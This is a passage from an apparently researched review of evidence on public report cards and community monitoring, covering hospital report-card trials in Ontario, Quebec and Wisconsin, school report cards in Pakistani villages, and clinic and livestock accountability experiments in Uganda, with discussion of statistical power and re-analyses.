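That is a remarkable change across a whole country in two or three years, but it is much harder to tell how much the stars contributed. The government rated nearly every facility, so there was no similar unrated group for comparison. From 2007 to 2017, Tanzania was also running a programme to improve buildings, staffing and equipment at the same kinds of facility, so a clinic that got a new roof and a second nurse through it would have scored better in 2017 even without a rating.

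As with low-scoring schools, some of the improvement was probably chance, and the scoring rule adds to this because one unlucky domain is enough for zero stars. A clinic might score 70% in three domains and 18% in the fourth because the assessors arrived on a bad day. If it scored 22% in that domain at the next visit, it would leave the bottom grade. A third of the facilities had zero stars and could not fall any lower, so errors in the second round could only raise their ratings or leave them unchanged. Staff also knew by then what the assessors would look for, and might have written the missing service charter without changing how they treated anyone.

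Even if all the improvement were real and caused by the programme, it would be unclear whether publishing the ratings contributed. Facilities also learned their own results, received a plan and answered to officials for following it. Any of these could have raised quality even if no patient knew the ratings. To isolate the effect of publication, the ministry would have had to keep some facilities' ratings private while giving them the same assessments, plans and supervision.

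## Randomised trials of publication alone

Researchers in Ontario randomly assigned hospitals to have their results published in an earlier or a later batch, which created the comparison group that Tanzania lacked.

### Cardiac care in Ontario

Tu, Donovan and colleagues (2009), in *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*, invited every acute hospital in the province that treated at least 15 heart attack patients a year, and all 86 agreed to take part. They published results for 44 hospitals in January 2004 and scheduled the other 42 for September 2005.

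The card had 12 measures of care for heart attacks and six for heart failure, all concerning what staff did, such as giving aspirin within six hours of arrival. The researchers sent their own nurses to read patients' files, so hospitals could not improve their scores by reporting them generously. The main outcome for each condition was a composite score, which was the number of listed treatments patients received as a percentage of the number they should have received. A patient who qualified for eight treatments and got six would add six to the first number and eight to the second.

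After a press conference, 28 television, 34 radio and 41 newspaper stories covered the first release, with an estimated audience of over 12 million. The second had no press release and received no coverage. Nurses then collected data on patients treated between April 2004 and March 2005, when only the early hospitals had seen their results.

| | Early hospitals, before and after | Delayed hospitals, before and after | Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
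|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack care | 57.4% to 65.6% | 56.5% to 63.6% | +1.5 (−2.2 to 5.1) |
| Heart failure care | 54.8% to 54.6% | 51.8% to 53.6% | +0.6 (−4.5 to 5.7) |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attack | 11.7% to 9.8% | 12.2% to 12.2% | −2.5 (−4.9 to −0.1) |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart failure | 11.3% to 9.6% | 10.4% to 10.6% | −1.1 (−3.2 to 0.9) |

On both main outcomes, the difference between the groups was small and could easily have been due to chance. The intervals make a gain of much more than five points unlikely but are compatible with a gain of two or three.

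The proportion of heart attack patients leaving hospital with a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, rose by 28 points in both the early and the delayed hospitals. Without the delayed group, the card would have looked like a success. Prang and colleagues list a before-and-after study of Hospital Compare in which the composite score for heart attack care rose by 3.3 points, but Ontario's delayed hospitals gained 7.1 points before anyone had published their results.

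The early hospitals had fewer deaths after heart attacks, and the confidence interval just excludes zero. But deaths were a secondary outcome, and the researchers tested so many outcomes that some would probably differ by chance. Four of the ten comparisons of death rates were statistically significant. All ten favoured the early hospitals, which is suggestive, but they involve overlapping groups of patients, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

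The size of the fall is also hard to explain. A difference of 2.5 points is about a fifth of all deaths within 30 days, yet care had hardly changed relative to the delayed hospitals. Tu and colleagues suggest that the combined effect of many small local projects may explain it. About two-fifths of the early hospitals worked on giving clot-dissolving drugs faster, and ten began letting emergency doctors give them without consulting a specialist. But the card had a measure for each of these, and neither improved significantly more in the early group. The result on deaths is therefore weak evidence that the card saved lives, though it is a good reason to run another trial.

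The publicity may have had little measured effect partly because hospitals in both groups responded to it. In a survey, 73% of the early hospitals said the card had led them to start at least one project to improve heart attack care. But 47% of the delayed hospitals said the same, though they had only heard about other hospitals' results. If the delayed hospitals' projects helped patients, they reduced the difference that the trial could detect. Hospitals also chose different measures to work on, so even a large improvement on one would barely change the average of all 12. Finally, the published figures described patients treated roughly three to five years earlier, so a manager could reasonably reply that things had changed since.

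The trial also doesn't quite test publication alone. The early hospitals received their own results in October 2003, three months before the press conference, while the delayed hospitals got theirs later. Any difference between the groups would therefore reflect private feedback and publicity together.

### Private results and public ones

*Administrative Data Feedback for Effective Cardiac Treatment* (Beck, Richard and colleagues, 2005) tested private feedback in neighbouring Quebec. Jack Tu, who led the Ontario study, also worked on this one. Half of the 76 hospitals received a report card on their heart attack care in May 2002, and the rest received theirs 14 months later. The card went to the chief executive, the head of the coronary care unit and the director of professional services, with paper copies and slides to show to colleagues.

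The main outcome was the percentage of older heart attack survivors who filled a prescription for a beta-blocker, a drug that reduces strain on the heart, within 30 days of leaving hospital. Among patients admitted the following winter, 74% did so at hospitals that had received their report cards and 76% at hospitals still waiting for theirs. After adjustment, the 95% interval for the difference ran from roughly four percentage points worse to five better with report cards. Prescribing had risen by about ten points in both groups since 1999.

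Both trials were designed to detect a difference of five points, so they don't rule out a smaller response to cards, public or private, in heart attack care. The typical gain from private feedback in other research is 2.7%, which is well inside both trials' confidence intervals. The Quebec result is therefore compatible with private feedback having its usual modest effect, and the Ontario result with publication adding a little to that effect or nothing at all.

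Neither trial compared hospitals with public results against hospitals with private ones. The Wisconsin study did, but not by random assignment. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, explain that the public report covered 24 hospitals because they served the area of the Alliance, a group of employers that buys health care together. The researchers randomised only the state's other 98 general hospitals, half to a private report and half to none.

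Bevan and Hamblin describe the study as a controlled experiment and take it as evidence that private knowledge of their performance does not strongly motivate hospitals. That inference depends on the Alliance's hospitals being comparable to the others. They were similar in size and earlier scores, but Hibbard and colleagues acknowledge that the Alliance's previous work on quality may have made its hospitals more ready to respond.

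About nine months after the report, the researchers asked hospitals which improvement activities they had under way:

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maternity care activities, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Heart care activities, out of four | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Working to reduce bleeding after delivery, among hospitals with poor maternity scores | 88% | 27% | 9% |

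These are the hospitals' own accounts, and the last row covers only 34 of them. Still, the gap between 88% and 27% is very large for hospitals that had the same kind of information about themselves. Managers in the public group were the most sceptical of the data, rating its validity at 2.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.6 in the private group. The public hospitals apparently acted on a measure they distrusted, which fits the idea that they were protecting their reputations. When asked how their scores would improve by the next report, 15% of the hospitals expected the improvement to come only from changes in how they coded cases, not from better care.

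Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, checked the scores two years later. Of the eight hospitals in the public report that had started with poor maternity scores, only one still had a poor score. In the private-report group, two-thirds of the hospitals that had started with poor scores still had them, and almost as many did in the group with no report. Chance alone should have improved scores about equally in all three groups.

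In a second analysis, however, which adjusted for hospital size and the noise in each score, the public and private groups improved by almost the same amount, and both improved significantly more than the group with no report. The public group's advantage returned when the researchers left out one large hospital, the only one in that group whose rating had fallen. They reported both versions, but leaving out a hospital that got worse would make almost any programme look more effective. The evidence that public reports improved care more than private ones is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they prompted more activity.

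Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays by the Alliance's members in the year before the report and the year after, and saw no shift from low-rated to higher-rated hospitals, either overall or in maternity or heart care. But patients had unusually little freedom to switch. More than 85% of doctors in the area worked with only one hospital, so a patient who wanted to change hospitals had to change doctors too.

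The report did affect what people thought, at least for a while. Before it came out, 40% of residents surveyed could name a hospital that it would rate poorly. Shortly afterwards, 63% of those who had seen or heard of it could do so, and two years later 46% could. If hospitals respond because they fear for their reputations, a single report will probably lose much of its effect within a couple of years.

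### School report cards in Pakistani villages

The strongest evidence that a report card can change how providers behave comes from a setting where users could easily switch to another provider. In *Report Cards*, Andrabi, Das and Khwaja (2017) studied 112 villages in Punjab, Pakistan. The average village had about four public schools, which were almost free, and three private ones, which charged about 1,200 rupees (then $20) a year. Children rarely went to school outside their own village, so each village was its own small market.

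In 2004 the researchers tested around 12,000 children in English, mathematics and Urdu. They then chose half of the villages at random to receive report cards. Each family's card gave their child's scores on the first page and the average score and rank of every school in the village on the second. The researchers also told schools and parents that they would repeat the exercise a year later.

After a year, average test scores were 0.11 standard deviations higher in the villages with cards than in the comparison villages (the published standard errors imply a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.20). Children in the villages with cards had learned 42% more over the year. Private schools there charged 187 rupees, or 17%, less a year (interval about 58 to 316 rupees). The share of primary-age children in school was 3.2 percentage points higher (interval about 0.6 to 5.9), or around 40 more children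 per village. The programme, including the tests, cost $1 per child.

Children in private schools with low initial scores gained 0.31 standard deviations. Private schools with high initial scores didn't improve, but they cut their fees by about 340 rupees. Children in public schools gained 0.09 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The weakest private schools were also more likely to close, and Andrabi and colleagues estimate that the cards led to about six extra closures.

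It may seem odd that fees fell while teaching improved. Andrabi and colleagues explain it with a model that the economist Wolinsky published in 1983, in which poor information lets good schools charge more than good teaching costs. Suppose good teaching costs a school *g* rupees per pupil and bad teaching costs *b*. Parents cannot observe quality directly, but a proportion *D* of them would notice if a school charged a price *p* for good teaching and delivered bad. Those parents would leave, and the school would lose its profit of *p* − *g* on each of their children. On each of the others, it would save *g* − *b*. Cheating does not pay as long as

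(*p* − *g*) × *D* ≥ (*g* − *b*) × (1 − *D*).

Suppose good teaching costs a school 800 rupees per pupil and bad teaching costs 500. If half of parents would notice bad teaching, the price must be at least 1,100 rupees. Below that, the school would make more money by teaching badly, and parents who understood this would not trust it. If a report card raises the proportion who would notice to three-quarters, a price of 900 is enough. The good school's profit falls from 300 rupees per pupil to 100, and parents get the same teaching for less. A weak school has no such profit to give up, so it must teach better to keep its pupils.

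This account requires that parents can leave and that private school owners believe they might, but few parents need to leave. The cards did not detectably increase the overall share of children changing schools. Among the weak private schools, gains were larger in villages with more competition (0.40 standard deviations compared with 0.15), although the difference could be due to chance.

The rural clinic in Uganda has no fees to lose or cut, so it faces very little of this pressure. Its patients are also less able to compare providers, because someone with a fever needs treatment that day from whoever is near, while a parent can take months to choose a school and then watch a child learn. In the school study, the researchers deliberately sampled villages with at least one private school, so their main results provide little evidence about places with a single provider.

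The public schools are a closer match for the clinic because they could not lose fees either. Their gains did not depend on how much competition there was. Andrabi and colleagues think parents put pressure on the teachers directly. In the villages with cards, parents were more likely to have met their child's teacher or to know the teacher's name. They did not spend more time or money on their children's education, so extra help at home probably does not explain the better results. Even so, the improvement in public schools was less than a third of that in the weak private schools.

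This was arguably more than publication alone, because the researchers handed the cards to parents and schools at a meeting. But the people running the meeting only explained what the figures meant and did not discuss what anyone should do about them. Nobody organised parents to monitor teachers or agree on a plan, so the programme lacked most of what community participation involves.

The meetings also let people learn the results together, which is the first step in the citizen-pressure channel and may explain why parents and teachers had more contact afterwards. Every village that received cards also had a meeting, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the gathering from that of the cards. The intervention is best described as publication delivered with unusual care. Only 37% of adults in the average village were literate, so many parents could not have read a card unaided.

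### What the reviews conclude

*Impact of public release of performance data on the behaviour of healthcare consumers and providers* (2018), a systematic review from Cochrane, covers health care research published up to June 2017. It included randomised trials and non-randomised studies that had a control group or repeated measurements over time. Only 12 studies qualified, four of them randomised trials. Eight of the 12 came from the United States and one each from Canada, China, Korea and the Netherlands.

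| Effect of publication on | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Users' long-term choices | 3 studies, 18,294 members of insurance plans | Little or no difference |
| Providers' decisions about which care to give | 4 studies, 3 million births and 67 providers | Little or no difference |
| Providers' performance | 1 study, 82 providers | Little or no difference |
| Patients' outcomes | 5 studies, 315,092 hospital stays and 7,502 providers | Possibly a slight improvement |
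| Purchasers' decisions | None | Unknown |
| Harmful side effects | None | Unknown |

The reviewers rated the certainty of every finding as low, which in Cochrane's system means that the true effect could be substantially different. A finding of "little or no difference" therefore does not show that publication fails. The reviewers could not calculate an average effect because the studies varied too much in illness, measure and form of publication. They also judged the evidence inadequate to guide policy directly.

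If report cards change neither patients' choices nor providers' performance, it is hard to see why outcomes would improve. The Ontario trial likewise found fewer deaths but no measurable change in care. Hospitals may improve in ways that the usual measures miss, or the gains in outcomes may come from weaker study designs or chance.

A broader review, *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, is more favourable. Of the 27 studies it covers, on subjects ranging from surgical deaths to the prescribing of antibiotics and injections, 14 reported positive results. But counting positive results gives weak and strong studies equal weight. The review also includes research on the New York and Pennsylvania surgery ratings, where deaths can fall because surgeons turn away the sickest patients.

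The 2018 review reports no harm of that kind only because none of its 12 studies measured it. David Metcalfe, the review's lead author, warned in Cochrane's news item that publication could mislead patients, encourage gaming, lead providers to avoid high-risk cases and widen inequality. Only one study in the review gives evidence on inequality, and it suggested that publication may affect disadvantaged groups differently. If better-off patients are quicker to act on a report card, they will take the places at the best hospitals, and average outcomes could improve while the people with the worst care continue to receive it.

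## Three experiments in Ugandan clinics

In the Pakistani villages, the researchers explained the report cards and left parents to decide what to do about them. At about the same time, the economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson gave villages in rural Uganda report cards on their clinics, then also organised meetings at which residents and staff agreed on changes. Their 2009 paper, *Power to the People*, reported that deaths among young children fell by a third. *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2019) estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars had since been spent on programmes inspired by Björkman and Svensson's work.

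Researchers later ran two more experiments in Uganda. One kept the meetings but dropped the report card, and the other repeated the whole programme at many more clinics.

### What happened at the clinics

*Power to the People* covered 50 government clinics in nine districts. Björkman and Svensson grouped the clinics by district and by the size of the population they served, then chose half at random for the programme. Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017), in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*, describe the steps at those 25 clinics:

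1. Survey teams visited each clinic and about 100 households within five kilometres of it. Staff had reasons to misreport to their superiors, so the teams took figures from records that the clinic kept for its own use, such as patient registers, and counted staff on unannounced visits.
2. The researchers made a report card for each clinic on use, access, staff absence and how staff dealt with patients. It compared the clinic with others and with the national standard. They had it translated into local languages and added posters for people who couldn't read.
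3. Facilitators from local organisations presented the card at a village meeting held over two afternoons, which about 130 people attended. Women, young people and other groups first talked separately, so that local leaders would not dominate. Residents scored the clinic from 0 to 100 and listed problems that someone could fix with the money already available.
4. All the clinic's staff saw the same card at a half-day meeting of their own and assessed their own performance.
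5. Representatives of the village then met the staff for half a day. They used role play to bring up awkward subjects and agreed on a joint action plan, which set out what would change, when, and who would do it.
6. The facilitators came back for one day about six months later. Otherwise, residents did the monitoring themselves.

The plan carried no penalties. Each clinic had a management committee of local people, but it could not discipline staff. The health officials one level up could reprimand a nurse but not dismiss her. Residents could put pressure on staff only through praise, complaints and embarrassment.

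### Results after a year

*Power to the people?* (Donato and Garcia Mosqueira, 2016) reprints the original estimates next to its own. The table gives the original estimates, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Clinics without the programme | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients per month | 661 | +130 (11 to 249) |
| Births at the clinic per month | 9.2 | +5.3 (1.2 to 9.4) |
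| Staff absent on an unannounced visit | 47% | −13 points (−25 to −1) |
| Months with drugs out of stock | 50% | −15 points (−29 to −1) |
| Waiting time | 131 minutes | −12 minutes (−26 to 2) |
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 live births | 144 | −50 (−103 to 3) |

The clinics treated about a fifth more patients, and more of their staff came to work. These effects are large for ten or so half-days of meetings, though the intervals include much smaller ones. The estimate for child deaths is the least certain of the important results, since its interval runs from a fall of about 70% to a slight rise. The fall was concentrated among children born in 2004 and 2005. That makes sense if the programme worked, because the youngest children are the most likely to die and to need the clinic.

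Residents also seemed to be paying more attention. The share of households reporting that a local council meeting had discussed the clinic rose by 13 percentage points, from 33%. About a third of the programme clinics had a suggestion box, and none of the others did. But Donato and Garcia Mosqueira point out that four of the six measures in the original index of community monitoring were items such as suggestion boxes and posters on patients' rights. Staff could have put these up on their own after seeing the report card, so they are weak evidence that residents were applying pressure.

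### What the re-analysis confirmed and what it weakened

Donato and Garcia Mosqueira reproduced the main results from the original data, with funding from 3ie, an organisation that pays for evaluations of development programmes and for checks on published ones. Björkman and Svensson had already found one error in their own work. They had divided by the wrong standard deviation when combining several outcomes into one figure, which made the combined effects much too large. The corrected effect on monitoring tools was 0.68 standard deviations instead of 2.55. It remained statistically significant, as did nearly all the others.

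The claim about vaccinations did not hold up when Donato and Garcia Mosqueira compared changes over time for babies instead of final levels. They found no measurable gain. The original paper had compared vaccination rates only after the programme, though the survey had asked the same questions beforehand. Before the programme, 77% of children in the programme villages had already received the right number of doses for their age against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, compared with 68% in the other villages.

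Nobody had measured child deaths before the programme, so the researchers could not do the same check on them. They looked instead at something that could have made death rates differ beforehand. The organisations that ran the meetings had already been active in 64% of the programme communities and 48% of the others. After adjusting for this, the estimated reduction in deaths was 43 per 1,000 instead of 50, and it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.2). If the programme did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

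Björkman and Svensson objected that random assignment should already have dealt with such differences. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira replied that researchers commonly adjust for differences that arise by chance. The adjustment changed the estimate by only 15%, so it doesn't suggest that the earlier presence of these organisations explains the fall in deaths, but it was enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

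The survey also missed the death of a family's only young child, because interviewers asked about deaths only in households with a living child under five, and 42% of households had none. There is no obvious reason why this would have favoured either group, but it makes the death rates less reliable.

Donato and Garcia Mosqueira concluded that the programme had clearly changed how staff behaved and how many people used the clinics, but that policymakers should treat the health results with more caution.

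### Four years later, and meetings without a report card

The facilitators returned to the programme villages for three afternoons in 2007 and one day in 2008. They brought no new data and only discussed how the plans were going. In total, the programme took ten days over four years.

In 2009, Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues surveyed the same communities again. From 2006 to 2009, the death rate among children under five was 23% lower in the programme villages than in the comparison villages. The same method gave a 26% difference after the first year. People in the programme villages still used the clinics more, pregnant women received more of the recommended checks, and households had 14% fewer births. However, the two groups of clinics no longer differed in waiting times or the use of equipment during examinations. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from more people using the clinics,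 without the staff treating the average patient much better.

The researchers had meanwhile begun testing a cheaper version at 25 other clinics in the same districts. Measuring every clinic and preparing report cards is expensive, and they wanted to know whether this was worth the money. In 2007 they randomly chose 13 of these clinics to hold the same series of meetings, but gave residents and staff no data on performance, and they left the other 12 clinics without any program.

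The next table compares the effects of the full programme with the effects of the meetings alone after two years. The intervals again come from the published standard errors and are probably slightly too narrow because there are so few clinics.

| Effect compared with each experiment's own control clinics | Report card and meetings (25 clinics against 25) | Meetings only (13 against 12) |
|---|---|---|
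| Death rate under age five, as a ratio | 0.77 (0.60 to 0.99) | 0.87 (0.54 to 1.40) |
| Death rate under age one, as a ratio | 0.72 (0.51 to 1.03) | 0.98 (0.64 to 1.49) |
| Newborn deaths per 1,000 live births | −11.5 (−22.1 to −0.9) | −10.0 (−26.4 to 6.4) |
| Infants' weight for age, in standard deviations | +0.22 (0.02 to 0.42) | +0.20 (−0.02 to 0.42) |
| Outpatients per month | +98 (−28 to 223) | −101 (−211 to 10) |
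| Births at the clinic per month | +6.0 (−1.3 to 13.3) | −12.3 (−22.5 to −2.1) |

Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues concluded that meetings without information had little effect. The figures for clinic use support this conclusion, but the estimated gains in infants' weight were almost identical with and without information. The researchers acknowledge that the weight gains are hard to reconcile with their other results. The estimated falls in newborn deaths were also similar, although the raw number of newborn deaths hardly differed between the groups in the meetings-only experiment.

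### Why information might matter

The researchers base their explanation on the action plans. Both kinds of meeting drew similar numbers of people and produced about 13 agreed actions. But when residents had seen a report card, 88% of the actions were ones that staff or residents could take themselves, such as keeping to opening hours or reducing absence, compared with 50% when residents had not seen one. The other half of the actions in those plans depended on outsiders, for example asking the government for more money or for drugs to arrive on time.

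Staff and patients disagreed sharply about how the clinics were doing. In the first survey, the heads of clinics put the average wait at two minutes, while patients put it at close to two hours. The heads blamed low staff attendance on training and outreach work, which they could not document. They listed their main problems as money, staff and medicines, and never mentioned mistreatment of patients or staff shirking. Residents can hardly dispute this account without figures, but a report card lets them show that half the staff were missing and that a nearby clinic does better.

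The plans differ greatly, and their timing does not explain the difference. The full-programme villages revised their plans in 2007, when the meetings-only villages drew up theirs, and 80% of the actions in the revised plans were still local. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues also found that officials had not sent the programme clinics more money, drugs or supervision.

It is harder to show that the plans caused the improvements. Clinics with more local actions in their plans gained more patients, but nobody assigned those plans at random. Cooperative staff might make it easier both to agree on local changes and to attract patients. The card also listed absence and waiting times, so it isn't surprising that people who had just seen it included those problems in the plan. Staff who were ashamed of the figures could have agreed to the same actions without pressure from residents.

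### How large an effect 25 clinics can reveal

The meetings-only experiment was small enough that it could easily have missed a useful effect. Suppose researchers compare the average outcome in *n*₁ programme clinics with the average in *n*₂ others, using one value per clinic, such as outpatients per month. If they measure the gap between the averages in standard deviations of the outcome across clinics, its standard error is √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

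To be significant at the usual 5% level, a gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance will sometimes make the measured gap smaller than the true effect. To have an 80% probability of a significant result, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors further out. The two numbers add up to 2.8, so

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

In *Power to the People*, clinics without the programme averaged 660 outpatients per month in 2005, with a standard deviation of 175. These figures can be used to convert the effects into numbers of patients.

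| Clinics compared | Smallest detectable effect, in standard deviations | In outpatients per month |
|---|---|---|
| 13 against 12 | 1.12 | 196, or 30% |
| 25 against 25 | 0.79 | 139, or 21% |
| 94 against 93 | 0.41 | 72, or 11% |

Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues' own calculation gives almost the same percentages for their two experiments. The meetings-only experiment could reliably detect only effects bigger than 0.8 standard deviations, which is already large by any convention.

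In its first year, the full programme added about 130 outpatients per month and cut child mortality by 26%. If meetings alone had done as well, the experiment with 25 clinics would have had a 46% chance of finding a significant effect on outpatient numbers. The researchers calculated that the experiment had 80% power only if the meetings cut child mortality by 40%. On the same assumptions, it had about a 45% chance of detecting a 26% cut. So even if the report card added nothing, a finding of "no significant effect" was slightly more likely than not for each outcome.

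A fairer test compares the two programmes' effects directly. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues ran this test but warned that they had not designed the experiments for it. The difference was significant for outpatients and births at the clinic (p below 0.01). For deaths under age one, it was significant using the full programme's first year (p = 0.03) and less clear over the longer period (p = 0.10). For deaths under age five, it was not significant in either comparison.

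The result for births at the clinic is doubtful, though. It would mean that the meetings halved the number of births at these clinics, and it's hard to see how inviting women to discuss the clinic would drive so many of them away. More likely, the 13 clinics differed from the 12 for some unrelated reason. In that case, that difference also makes the meetings look less effective compared with the full programme than they really were.

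Another weakness of the comparison is that nobody randomly assigned clinics to one experiment or the other. Clinics in the meetings-only experiment were busier at the start, with about 785 outpatients per month compared with about 635 in the full-programme experiment. They also held their meetings when child mortality was lower. In 2005, about 34 children under five died for every 1,000 child-years in villages without the programme, compared with about 15 in the meetings-only control villages from 2007 to 2009. The surveys counted deaths somewhat differently, which may explain part of the drop. The full programme still had an effect during those later years, which suggests that improvement was still possible, but its clinics had begun working on their plans in 2005, when there was more to improve.

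Some villages got the card with meetings, others got meetings without the card, and the rest got neither. No village got the card alone, so even a perfect comparison could not have shown what the card does without meetings. If the card matters, as the researchers argue, posting it on the clinic door might have produced most of the effect with much less effort.

### ACT Health

About ten years after the original experiment, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson evaluated Accountability Can Transform (ACT) Health, a much larger programme closely modelled on that experiment. The programme covered 376 health centres in 16 districts, and the researchers followed more than 14,000 households.

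About 50 residents and four staff attended the average interface meeting. Facilitators then returned every six months to check on progress, making three visits before the final survey.

The 2019 working paper divides the programme into two parts. One was the report card together with the separate meetings at which residents and staff discussed it. The other was the interface meeting. The researchers assigned each part at random, in what statisticians call a factorial design, which produces four groups:

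| | No interface meeting | Interface meeting |
|---|---|---|
| No report card or separate meetings | Nothing | Interface meeting only |
| Report card and separate meetings | Card and separate meetings only | Whole programme |

This design is much better for finding out which part matters, because all four groups come from the same places and years. If the effects of the two parts add up, researchers can also compare all the centres that got a part with all those that didn't. With about 188 centres on each side of that comparison, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.29 standard deviations.

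Raffler and colleagues found that neither the report card and its discussion nor the interface meeting improved health or reduced child deaths. The group with only an interface meeting resembles the meetings-only experiment, and its lack of health gains fits the earlier conclusion that talking without data achieves little. But the card and its discussion did no better on health, so the trial doesn't support the idea that meetings failed because they lacked information. The trial also didn't test publication alone, since every village that saw a card also had a meeting about it.

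In their 2026 article, Raffler and colleagues focus on 187 of the centres and 7,288 households, comparing the full programme with no programme. They measured results eight and 20 months after the programme began. Treatment quality improved slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations, and patients were slightly more satisfied. On average, clinic use, child mortality and other health outcomes did not change significantly at either point.

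That estimate for treatment quality is far more precise than the 0.41 in the table would suggest, because the formula is for a single measure with one value per clinic and no earlier data. A study that combines several measures and adjusts for each clinic's starting level can detect much smaller effects.

Residents did not monitor or confront health workers noticeably more than before. Since treatment improved without more pressure from residents or more use of the clinics, the researchers attribute the gain to the programme's direct effect on staff. The working paper also reports that treatment improved more where local government officials had attended the sessions, so their involvement may matter too. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, and officials may have chosen to attend where clinics were already more promising.

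### Why the larger trial found less

Raffler and colleagues favour the explanation that these programmes have larger effects where health is worse at the start. Uganda's child mortality was 117 per 1,000 live births at the time of *Power to the People* and had fallen to 59 by the time ACT Health began. Within ACT Health, child deaths did fall significantly in the least developed areas with the highest earlier death rates, and treatment quality improved more there. Raffler and colleagues also compare similar programmes in six settings, including Sierra Leone, India, Indonesia and Tanzania, and find larger effects where health was worse.

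A lower death rate does not by itself explain why a programme would stop working. Cutting deaths by a third would save 39 children per 1,000 at the old rate and about 20 at the new one. The smaller drop would be harder to detect, but the proportional effect would be the same. The lower rate could explain the change only if the remaining deaths were harder for a village clinic to prevent. They may well have been, because Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues mention large national vaccination campaigns during their study, which may have saved some of the children whom clinics could otherwise have saved.

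Staff conduct, however, had not obviously improved. On an unannounced visit before ACT Health, only 27% of staff were present, compared with roughly half before *Power to the People*. The surveys may have counted differently, but residents probably still had reason to complain. Better child health might explain why fewer lives were saved, but not why residents failed to put pressure on clinics where most of the staff were missing.

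There are also reasons to doubt the subgroup result. In the working paper, child deaths fell in the areas where earlier mortality was close to that in *Power to the People*, but neither use of the clinics nor treatment quality changed there, so it is unclear how the programme could have saved children's lives. The researchers also examined many subgroups, so this result could be due to chance. A problem with the comparison across six settings is that the programmes also differed in many other ways.

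The way organisations ran the programme may also have mattered. In the two earlier experiments, 18 local organisations covered 38 clinics, about two each, and many had already worked in those villages. ACT Health relied on three partner organisations for far more clinics, so its facilitators may have known the villages less well, although they returned more regularly. The ACT Health working paper describes a report card on residents' knowledge of their rights, use of services and opinion of the care, while the earlier card also covered staff absence. If Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues are right that residents need facts about what staff are doing, a card without such facts would be less useful. No group in ACT Health received the older card, so this remains a guess.

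Chance probably explains part of the gap, especially for child deaths. Given the standard error in *Power to the People*, the estimated fall in deaths had to be about 31% or more to be significant even at the looser 10% level. If the programme really cut deaths by 15%, the experiment could have found a significant effect only if its estimate was at least twice the true one. Small studies that become famous for large effects have often overestimated them in this way, and bigger studies then tend to find smaller effects.

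The four-year follow-up recorded new deaths and found a similar reduction, but it is weaker evidence against chance than it seems because it covered the same 50 communities. If the 25 programme villages happened to have healthier children before the first meeting, they would probably still have had healthier children four years later. An earlier difference of this kind explained the first-year vaccination results, and nobody measured deaths before the programme to rule one out for mortality. The evidence for the growth in outpatients is stronger, because the programme clinics started with fewer patients than the others and ended with more.

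ACT Health is a better guide than *Power to the People* to what such a programme would do now. It was several times larger, and its starting child mortality rate was much closer to the median for sub-Saharan Africa. As of 2017, only five countries in the region had child mortality rates near Uganda's at the time of *Power to the People*.

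## Trials in other countries and in schools

In ACT Health, the report card and its discussion did not improve health on average, and neither did the interface meeting or the two combined. The combination did better in similarly designed studies of livestock projects and primary schools, possibly because residents could do much of the work themselves there.

### Training and rankings for livestock projects

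Fiala and Premand (2018), in *Social accountability and service delivery*, studied a government programme that paid for small projects in northern Uganda. Communities proposed the projects, and about two-thirds chose livestock, which went to individual households. Projects could go wrong if officials took some of the money or insisted on a poor supplier in return for a bribe, or if owners neglected the animals.

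The Inspectorate of Government, Uganda's anti-corruption agency, offered six days of training to 634 randomly chosen communities out of 940. Each community elected extra members to a monitoring committee. They learned to check purchases, keep records, write monthly reports and complain to officials. They could take a complaint to the Inspectorate's local office or text a national corruption hotline.

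After the projects were complete, survey teams inspected the animals and the researchers turned the results into report cards. Each card covered the animals' health and productivity, the district veterinary officer's help, and value for money. It also ranked the community's project against others in the district. A facilitator presented the card at a meeting, led a discussion of what people could do about the results, and did not return, so even communities that got only the card had a little participation.

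This stage covered 574 communities. In the 99 that got neither the training nor the card, households owned an average of 2.24 cattle. The table compares the other groups with these 99 communities. Its intervals were calculated from the published standard errors and, for the last row, the p-value.

| | Communities | Extra cattle per household (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Card only | 95 | +0.10 (−0.34 to 0.53) |
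| Training only | 192 | +0.13 (−0.28 to 0.54) |
| Card and training | 188 | +0.61 (0.11 to 1.10) |

Fiala and Premand conclude that neither part of the programme works without the other. They value the extra animals at about $1,140 per community, roughly what the programme cost.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. If the effects of the card and the training added up, households with both would have had about 0.2 extra cattle. They had about 0.4 more than that, but the interval for this surplus runs from −0.30 to 1.07, so it could be due to chance. Adding the card to the training raised the number of cattle by 0.48, just short of significance (p = 0.055).

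The timing also makes it hard to attribute an extra half a cow per household to the card. The survey took place three to five months after communities received their cards in February and March 2016. Cows are pregnant for about nine months, so the card could hardly have led to extra births by then. It could only have led people to lose or sell fewer animals, or to buy or recover some. Before anyone had seen a card, the communities due to get one already scored about 0.17 standard deviations higher on the number of animals received and still present. That gap was not significant, but a chance difference at the start can later look like an effect of the card.

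There is some evidence that the training helped on its own. Before the cards came out, the survey teams inspected the animals and found that 18.4% of those in untrained communities were dead, stolen or sold. The figure was 4.5 percentage points lower in trained communities (interval 1.0 to 8.0).

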